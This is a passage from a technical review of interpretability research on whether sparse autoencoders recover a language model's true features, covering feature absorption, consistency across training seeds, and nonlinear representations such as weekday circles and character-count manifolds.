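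Peng and colleagues also show that a dictionary that is too small will still approximately recover the most common features, as long as it has the right number of active latents and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The guarantee covers each feature whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit. This guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², a dictionary with 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only on the order of 100 features, though in simulations it recovered far more.

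### Nonlinear models

All these theorems assume that activations are weighted sums of directions. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence no longer determines the sources if x is an unknown nonlinear function of them. Their construction works on any two continuous measurements. It replaces x₁ with the proportion of inputs that have a smaller x₁, then replaces x₂ with the proportion that have a smaller x₂ among inputs with the same x₁. The two new numbers are independent whatever produced the data, and starting with x₂ generally gives a different pair.

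Locatello and colleagues extended the point in 2019 to neural networks that try to separate the factors behind images, such as an object's shape and position. They showed that for any model with independent factors, infinitely many others produce the same data from factors that thoroughly mix the original ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated ones without labels. Joshi and colleagues cite both results as proof that recovering hidden variables from data requires some added structure. A sparse autoencoder adds such structure by assuming that features combine in linear, sparse sums, so the negative results do not apply to it directly. They would apply to any features that a network encodes in some other way.

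Language models also have some structure of their own, because their last step is linear. Let f(x) be the final vector for a text x and g(y) the unembedding vector for token y. Then

log P(y | x) − log P(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model gives every token the same probability, its vectors f′ and g′ must give the same value on the right side of the equation. If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) span every dimension in both models, comparing enough tokens gives f′(x) = Rf(x), where R is a single invertible matrix for all texts. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved this in 2021. Two models with identical predictions therefore have the same final representation up to an invertible linear map. But R is the same freedom that this section began with, so the theorem does not determine which directions are features.

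In 2024, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues dropped the requirement that the tokens cover every dimension and asked which linear patterns models with the same predictions must still share. One such pattern is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, either all of these models have a given pattern or none do. They need not share angles and lengths in general, so one model could store two concepts at right angles and another could store them close together. Both theorems cover the vectors just before the output and require exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models do not have.

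Researchers can narrow the choice further by controlling how their data vary. Joshi and colleagues train sparse shift autoencoders on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. The autoencoders provably recover the concepts that change, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method recovers only a mixture of the two.

### Absorption

A feature dictionary can also fail to be unique when one concept implies another. Suppose 10% of inputs are about dogs and 20% are about other animals. The network represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular directions, d₁ and d₂, and uses both for dogs. A dictionary with two latents could use these same directions, with one latent for all animals and one for dogs. It could instead have one latent that fires only for other animals, with direction d₁, and one that fires only for dogs, with direction d₁ + d₂.

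| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents: "animal" and "dog" | Active latents: "non-dog animal" and "dog, including animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Other animal | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so training with a sparsity objective favors the one that does not match the network. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, because the "dog" latent has absorbed the "animal" direction. They prove that the total activation falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general one. Their proof allows the combined direction to be longer than the others. If it must have length 1, as in most autoencoders, the latent's activation on dogs rises to √2 and the average total activation is 0.34 instead of 0.3, which is still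 below the 0.4 of the dictionary that matches the network.

In toy experiments, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on sums of four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, absorption appeared. Absorption weakened but did not vanish when the general feature varied in strength, or when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time.

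They looked for evidence in a real model using a word's first letter, a general property that anyone can check. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word, trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for that model. One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's "starts with S" direction.

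Ablating the "short" latent changed the model's answer for that word far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had this effect. The model was therefore using a "starts with S" direction on "short", as on other words, even though the main latent, which seemed to represent that property, did not fire. Someone who ablated only the main latent would wrongly conclude that the property played no part in how the model spells "short".

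Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They measured it only for first letters, so its frequency among other concepts is unknown. They think they underestimated it even for first letters, because they counted a case only if the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominated.

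### Remedies

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced, train several nested dictionaries at once. Each dictionary contains the smaller ones and must reconstruct the activations by itself. Suppose the smallest dictionary in the example has a single latent. If it is "animal", the reconstruction misses only the d₂ part of each dog, for an average squared error of 0.1. If it is "non-dog animal", the reconstruction misses dogs entirely, for an average of 0.2. This extra error outweighs the 0.1 reduction in active latents as long as the penalty per active latent is less than one unit of squared error.

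A side effect of this remedy is that the inner dictionary pulls a general latent towards its most common special case. With room for just one latent, the best direction is tilted 22.5° from "animal" towards "dog", because the tilt lowers the error from 0.1 to about 0.06.

Specific concepts can also disappear. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this happens, although confusingly they call it absorption too. Suppose k members of a family are active together, such as apple and banana, and each consists of a shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. Let λ be the cost of an active latent. A latent for each member costs λk. A single shared latent costs λ but loses the members' own parts, for a total of λ + α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

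λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two members and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues argue, less rigorously, that it falls to α², here 0.25, in a Matryoshka SAE. If so, this design, which protects general concepts, would lose specific ones at a lower penalty. They also report that Matryoshka variants performed best at moderate sparsity on SAEBench, an existing set of benchmarks, so the tradeoff may often be worthwhile.

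Allowing more latents to be active is another option. Peng and colleagues predict that large enough dictionaries will have separate latents for a general concept and its special cases. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. With 512 latents, one latent detected 88% to 100% of inputs beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". With 2,048, the corresponding latent detected all the "ah" inputs but only 24% to 39% of the others, and the latents for the other three prefixes now included part of the "a" direction. The general latent recovered at larger sizes. On average across letter prefixes, places and species, both general and specific concepts were easiest to find in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

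This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in wider dictionaries. But Peng and colleagues also raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When they raised the limit for small dictionaries as well, the dip disappeared. A tight limit on active latents is therefore a more likely cause than dictionary size, which fits the higher absorption that Chanin and colleagues saw in sparser dictionaries. Loosening the limit can make latents less precise, though. In Gemma Scope, first-letter latents in the least sparse autoencoders missed few words but often fired on the wrong ones.

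Even a dictionary with separate latents for "animal" and "dog" leaves some freedom. Peng and colleagues point out that for any λ ≥ 0 (here just a number, not a penalty),

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ = (a₁ + λa₂)d₁ + a₂(d₂ − λd₁)

If "dog" never occurs without "animal", both sides have the same latents active on every input. With λ = 1, this is the change from (3, 1) to (4, 1) at the start of this section. Their theorem for such hierarchies therefore guarantees recovery of when each latent fires, but not of its exact direction.

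### A unique optimum and the network's computation

Language model activations probably meet some of these conditions. Features that are usually absent are not Gaussian, and the number of active latents, a few hundred, is well below half the largest possible spark. It is much less plausible that features combine freely, because many concepts in language imply or exclude one another. The noise is also substantial. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee is of little use for errors that large. The theorems therefore give some reason to expect a stable answer for independent, freely combining features, but almost none for families of related concepts.

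Uniqueness is easy to obtain, and it isn't evidence that a network uses the features in a dictionary. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, has a unique solution whenever no two of those variances are equal, but few people would conclude that a network computes with its principal components. Similarly, a sparsity objective can have a unique optimum made up of the features "non-dog animal" and "dog, including animal". Every training run could then find this pair, whether or not the network uses it.

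Under the recovery theorems, if sparse codes and a fixed dictionary produced the data, both can be recovered from the data. A language model's activations are instead produced by its weights, and researchers are still trying to find out whether the weights' workings amount to a sparse dictionary. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the existence of true features as a postulate and test its predictions.

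Interventions provide a different kind of evidence because they involve the rest of the network. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that researchers usually count a known feature as recovered if some latent's direction is similar enough to it. The paper intervenes on latents in a setting where the true features are known, and finds that a latent that never fires for a feature can still steer it precisely. So we can't reliably infer what a latent's direction does from when the latent fires.

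But interventions do not always distinguish between the candidates. Zhang and colleagues added the direction for a general category to the residual stream of Pythia 160M, which made the model favour words for that category more. Adding the direction for one of the category's members had the same median effect. Deciding whether the network treats "animal" as a single variable would require finding the later components that read the "animal" direction and checking whether they respond to it in the same way for dogs as for other animals.

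## Do separately trained dictionaries find the same features?

Researchers can test whether a dictionary is unique by training several on the same activations and comparing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). If autoencoders found canonical units, a larger dictionary would contain everything in a smaller one plus whatever the smaller one had missed. Starting training from different random weights would also change only the order of the latents.

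### Larger dictionaries

Larger dictionaries also divide single latents from smaller ones into several, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues described a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Splitting makes it hard to tell how much of a larger dictionary is new, though it would do little harm if small dictionaries were simply coarser versions of large ones.

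Leask and colleagues devised SAE stitching to find out. They take a latent from a larger autoencoder, add its contribution to a smaller one's reconstruction, and see whether the error falls. Suppose the activation is (3, 2) and the smaller autoencoder reconstructs it as (3, 0). Adding a latent that contributes (0, 2) removes the error, so it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding one that contributes (3, 0) gives (6, 0), which is further from the target, because the smaller dictionary already had that information. Such a latent can replace the corresponding latents in the smaller dictionary, but adding it alongside them doesn't improve the reconstruction.

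Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. There were too many combinations of latents to try, so they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%, about half of the difference between the two autoencoders. The researchers could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping the others in groups. The same procedure worked on two Gemma Scope autoencoders, though with a threshold of 0.4.

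The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, not just coarse. Stitching only compares one dictionary with another, so it can't show that any dictionary is complete.

### Breaking latents into parts

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". A sparsity objective can reward such compounds, as in the earlier "red triangle" example. To look for them, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. Its inputs are the directions dᵢ themselves instead of a language model's activations, and it approximates each one as

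dᵢ ≈ c + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ mⱼ

where c is a constant offset, the mⱼ are the directions of its own latents (meta-latents) and most of the weights gᵢⱼ are zero. They used a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents and allowed 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each direction.

A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries consist partly of combinations of latents found in small ones.

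This is good evidence that the directions are not atomic in a geometric sense, because they share interpretable parts. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein, since "famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck. The result also doesn't show that the network assembles "Einstein" from these parts, because related concepts might have similar directions for other reasons. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes for each task, and in their probing tests the effect of size depended on the dataset.

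### Changing only the random seed

Comparing dictionaries of the same size tests uniqueness more directly. In GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a counterpart in another dictionary of equal size, again using a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

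Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent exactly one partner and maximises the average similarity between partners. Every latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary. They matched the two kinds of vector separately and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each match. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% in dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

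Even 42% is far more than chance would produce. The closest of 32,768 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15 to a given latent. Some unshared latents were also interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 for detection, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. With nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

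Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think this pessimism is premature. They want researchers to report consistency between runs as a standard measure of quality, and propose the average similarity of the best one-to-one pairing π between two dictionaries a and b:

PW-MCC = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

A pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient of 1 means that two dictionaries contain the same directions up to sign. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest latents. With 16,384 latents in total, they reached 0.80 on the residual stream of Pythia 160M.

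That average of 0.80 conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's figure than it seems to. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and a quarter had 0.35, the average would still be 0.80, but a quarter of the latents would have no real counterpart. Song and colleagues also ignored encoder vectors and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Still, they show that the measure tracks meaning. When a language model rated how alike the descriptions of paired latents were, on a scale of 1 to 10, the average was 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 (83% of the total) and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11. Latents that fired often were also more consistent, averaging a similarity of 0.96 in the most frequent group and 0.51 in the rarest.

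The two groups disagree about which design is more stable. Song and colleagues rank TopK first, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older design that penalises total activation (an L1 penalty). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) support Paulo and Belrose with a much larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent had a counterpart in the other 95 runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). With an L1 penalty and a similar number of active latents, 81% were stable and 0.3% unstable, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Song and colleagues may have reached the opposite ranking because their L1 dictionary contained many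 latents that rarely fired, which lowered its average stability.

For many purposes, the unstable latents may not matter much. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often, but removing them still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automated descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable ones, so many of them respond to spelling rather than meaning. But a researcher looking for a rare behaviour may need the unstable latents. Barez and colleagues also warn that a difference between two autoencoder designs means little if it is smaller than the difference between two seeds.

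Consistency across dictionaries distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which the interpretability scores discussed earlier largely did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, though many latents still had descriptions that scored well.

### Making runs agree

Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more stable. Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues developed for vision models, tie each direction to representative points computed from the data. Song and colleagues caution that these constraints may reduce the SAEs' ability to represent the data. Other researchers combine several autoencoders, or train them on text that the language model wrote.

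This sacrifice can be avoided. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, but the method requires the extra runs.

Stability across runs is weaker evidence that the network uses the learned directions when that stability comes from a constraint. If every run must build its directions from the same points, the runs will tend to agree whether or not the network uses those directions.

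### What each design can find

Two autoencoder designs could find different features even if each found the same ones every time it was trained. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every autoencoder design makes an assumption about how a network arranges its concepts, and that a latent can isolate a concept only if the assumption holds.

The argument starts from the region of activation space in which a latent fires. A ReLU latent fires when w · x + c is above zero, which is true on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each latent, also has flat boundaries. If a network represents cold, mild and hot weather as lengths 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction, one latent can fire for hot alone, or for mild and hot together, but no latent can fire for mild alone.

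If we ignore constant offsets, doubling the activation fed to a TopK autoencoder doubles every latent's score, so TopK selects the same k latents. It therefore separates concepts by direction, not length. It also uses k latents on every input, although one concept may need a single dimension and another several.

Hindupur and colleagues built an autoencoder called SpaDE that allows concepts to differ in dimension and have curved boundaries, and report that it identified concepts the usual designs missed. They expect no single design to be best everywhere. The choice of design limits which concepts can have their own latent, but not necessarily what a dictionary preserves. In the weather example, the "mild or hot" latent fires without the "hot" latent only when it's mild, so anyone who looked at both could still identify mild weather.

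### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the right list of features for a language model, but researchers can make artificial activations from a list they choose. Korznikov and colleagues did this with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 directions active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although each explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

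TopK succeeded in the easier version, so the data contained enough information to find the features. The other designs therefore failed because of how they were trained or what they were trained to do. But the test had unusually many active features, one for every five dimensions. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active, had about one active latent for every 14 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to real activations, because partly random versions of TopK did nearly as well on them as the fully trained version.

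The random baselines' high scores on standard benchmarks also raise the possibility that different seeds give different dictionaries because directions stay near their random starting points. In one training run on Gemma, the autoencoder explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training, against 86% at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved from where they started.

The consistency results suggest that many latents move much further from their random starts than one of the baselines allows. That baseline keeps each latent so close to its start that its similarity with a given target can reach only about 0.6. Two latents from different runs that both turned that far towards the same target would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. But in GPT-2, at least, more than half of the latents pass a threshold of 0.7 in nearly every run. Fully trained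 autoencoders also did somewhat better than the baselines on the benchmarks, with a significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts.

Separate runs can disagree even when their latents closely match the true features. Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 latents for 80 known features. The average similarity between the features and their best-matching latents was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because with more latents than features, each run can represent the same feature in slightly different ways. With 80 latents for 800 features, both numbers fell, to 0.75 and 0.60.

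Dictionaries can match even when they are trained on separately trained networks. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025), pairs of networks learned to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair mixed their shared features differently, so their neurons matched poorly. The latents of autoencoders trained on these networks matched much better than the neurons did for the 16- and 32-neuron networks, but worse for the 8-neuron networks, possibly because those two networks had fewer features in common.

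### Why runs disagree

One explanation is poor optimisation. Paulo and Belrose point out that an autoencoder's training objective has many local optima, so a run can settle on a dictionary that is not the best available. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. If optimisation is the main problem, the runs with the lowest loss should agree with one another more than the other runs do. Researchers could also use artificial data to start an autoencoder at the true features. If training then moved it away from them while lowering the loss, the problem would be the objective rather than the optimiser.

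Alternatively, the network may have a vast number of real features, with each run finding a different sample of the rare ones. This would explain why latents that activate more often are found more consistently across runs, and why unshared latents can have good descriptions. It also fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlapped less, which would be surprising if the dictionaries were close to capturing all the features.

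Researchers could test this explanation by stitching between dictionaries trained with different seeds, as Leask and colleagues did between dictionaries of different sizes. They would add a latent found only in run A to run B's reconstruction and measure the change in error on the inputs where the latent fires. If the error falls, run B's dictionary lacked information that the latent carries. If the error grows, run B's dictionary already had that information but divided it differently among its latents.

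In that second case there may be no single right division. Gerasimov and colleagues report that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a concept with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of latents. They found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable latents of different runs differed individually but spanned similar subspaces. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those subspaces had an effective size of about 60% of the full space, and even a random subspace that large would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical random vector.

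They also showed how such a pattern can arise, using artificial activations in 32 dimensions made from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The plane was more consistent across runs than the directions within it.

But in this case a correct list did exist, because the researchers had written it themselves. They recovered part of it by looking at inputs on which only one unstable latent was active. Agreement on a subspace therefore can't show that the features within it are arbitrary. To show that, researchers would have to examine the network as well as the dictionary, and check whether later components respond differently to different directions in the subspace. If rotating the latents within the subspace left them as sparse and as good at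 predicting what later layers do, there would be little reason to call any one list correct.

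## Are a network's concepts directions that add and scale?

A sparse autoencoder's latents can match a network's concepts only if the network itself represents concepts as scaled directions that add up, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. In July 2024, Olah divided it into two claims, which Hewitt (2026) quotes in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*:

- composition as addition: a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors;
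- intensity as scaling: the length of a feature's vector reflects how strongly the feature is present, or how confident the model is that it is.

On this view, the activation for informally written feedback would be a·v_feedback + b·v_informal, plus vectors for whatever else the text contains. If it were unclear whether a text meant Monday, the Monday vector would be shorter. Moving further along a direction should therefore give more of the same concept, and adding two directions should give both concepts.

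### The weak form and the strong form

Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguished two forms of the hypothesis in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak form is that networks represent some concepts as directions, and the strong form is that they represent all concepts this way.

The weak form has good support. In early word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio found in 2016 that linear classifiers could extract features such as cats and dogs increasingly well from the deeper layers of vision models, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). Probes show only that a concept is decodable, but steering adds causal evidence. Researchers usually take the difference v between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then add a multiple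 of it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Maczan (*As a Language Model*, 2026) studied disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". In eight open models, disclaimers were more common when the prompt used the chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction that controlled the disclaimers. Removing it made them rarer, and adding it made them more common even without the template. A random direction of the same size had little effect.

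Superposition makes steering imprecise even if every concept is a direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts can't all have perpendicular directions in a plane. If their directions are 120° apart, adding one unit of the first lowers the reading along each of the others by half a unit. A direction can also pick up correlated concepts from the examples used to find it, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes. A probe for gender can pick up profession in the same way. Both problems make a failed steering experiment hard to interpret, but neither refutes the hypothesis that concepts are directions.

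The strong form matters more for the search for a complete dictionary. If every concept is a direction and every direction has a meaning people can understand, a long enough list of directions would describe the whole computation. Smith argues that finding many linear features is little evidence for the strong form, because researchers may be treating the examples that fit their model as typical of the rest.

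A network may also have knowledge that it doesn't store as a feature. A chess program has to know how knights move, but this knowledge could consist of many circuits and heuristics that together produce legal moves, with no direction for the rule. Smith calls this tacit representation, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Some such knowledge seems unavoidable, since a program that looked up an explicit rule would still need a way to apply it. A defender could reply that only intermediate results have to be directions, and that the weights perform the rest of the computation. Smith considers that version more defensible but is still sceptical, and wrote in a later review that the essay should have been called "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong".

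### Days of the week in a circle

The mildest exceptions are concepts that need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or never active together, such as breeds of dog. Otherwise the feature is irreducible. Real activations seldom meet either condition exactly, so the paper measures how closely they meet each one.

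A circle scores as largely irreducible. Suppose day k of the week has the coordinates

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

Each coordinate nearly determines the other, so the two are not independent. They are also not active one at a time, because any straight line in the plane touches at most two of the seven points.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping similar directions from a GPT-2 autoencoder into 1,000 clusters. Days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order, and all three clusters ranked in the top 28 for irreducibility. GPT-2 almost always failed at calendar arithmetic, so the researchers tested whether two larger models use circles like these, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

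The researchers then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as patching the entire layer, so later layers use the circle to identify the day in the question.

That result leaves open how the model does the arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, when asked for the month six months after August, adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at layer 18, using 28 neurons that also handle weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers patched activations from month questions into prompts such as "a+b=", the model produced the predicted number (or that number plus 100) more than 60% of the time, and never a month. The addition does use circles, but they represent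 numbers and have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. The weekday circle therefore supplies an input to the calculation, but the model does not add two days to Monday by rotating two steps round it.

The circle may not be continuous either. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Steering the model halfway to the next day changed its guess of a train's time by about a minute, whereas an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The days behave like seven separate states, although continuity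 is unusually hard to detect in a concept with only seven values.

Two of Gupta and colleagues' results support Olah's claims. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain, which fits the claim that scaling represents intensity. At an even split, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. In excerpts from the web, the preceding words mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector and left their arrangement intact, which fits the claim that concepts combine by addition. The circle is therefore an exception to the idea that each feature has one dimension, but is otherwise close to what the hypothesis predicts.

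### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute the current line's length, the maximum line length, and whether the next word fits.

Attention heads add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents the total as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions (a one-dimensional manifold). A family of latents covers the curve, each firing for a limited range of totals. The researchers compare these latents to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

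Other heads then "twist" the curve to compare the count with the line width. A simplified version, in which the curve is part of a circle, shows why bending helps. Place the count c at angle cθ and the width w at angle wθ. An attention score is a dot product, and if a head rotates the count by a further dθ, the score is proportional to

cos((w − c − d)θ)

The head responds most when exactly d characters remain. If d = 8, that happens when the count c is 72 and the width w is 80, or when they are 52 and 60. If the model stored both numbers as lengths along a single direction, their dot product would be cw, which is a poor measure of the gap between them. Several heads with different values of d can together estimate how much room is left.

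Finally, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* offers evidence that such a curve can be necessary. In a small transformer trained to predict line breaks, a curve representing character counts appeared at about the time the predictions became accurate. Removing the subspace that would later contain the curve had no effect early in training, but the effect grew as the curve formed.

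Larger counts are not scaled-up versions of smaller ones along the curve, because the vector for 80 characters is not twice the vector for 40. Addition still works between this subspace and the rest of the activation, and the last step is linear. A dictionary can also describe the curve, but only by dividing it among many latents, so curved features could use up the dictionary's capacity. The latents' labels may also mislead, since T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, reports that automated descriptions of the position latents often miss their role in counting.

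### Position stored as magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious exception in small networks that read one token at a time and keep a single state vector. The networks had to repeat a random sequence of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The obvious linear solution is to reserve a separate subspace of the state for each position.

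The smallest networks seemed to use something closer to decimal notation. The number 0.372 holds three digits in one quantity by giving each a different scale. Similarly, if each position has a tenth of the scale of the one before it, the state after reading A then B is

h = e_A + 0.1 e_B

where e_A and e_B are the vectors for the two tokens. After B then A, it is e_B + 0.1 e_A. Both orders use the same two directions, and the lengths show which token came first. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because reading a later token requires peeling off the larger ones before it.

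To test this, they changed one or more tokens in the state and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They compared replacing a subspace for each position, replacing subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and adding a scaled difference such as 0.1(e_C − e_B), with the scale learned for each position.

| Size of the state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
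| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspaces for neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled difference (onion) | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A weak search method probably doesn't explain the zeros, because the same method found linear subspaces in equally small networks of a different design. The smallest networks also had two properties that fit the onion account. They solved the task at least 95% of the time, and the gates that control how much of each new token enters the state closed gradually over the sequence.

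This contradicts the strong form, because the length of e_A indicates A's position instead of its intensity. The result is still consistent with concepts adding, since the successful edit added a vector. It may also be weak evidence about large language models, because the networks were tiny, weren't transformers, and used separate subspaces once they had enough room.

### One vector with four effects

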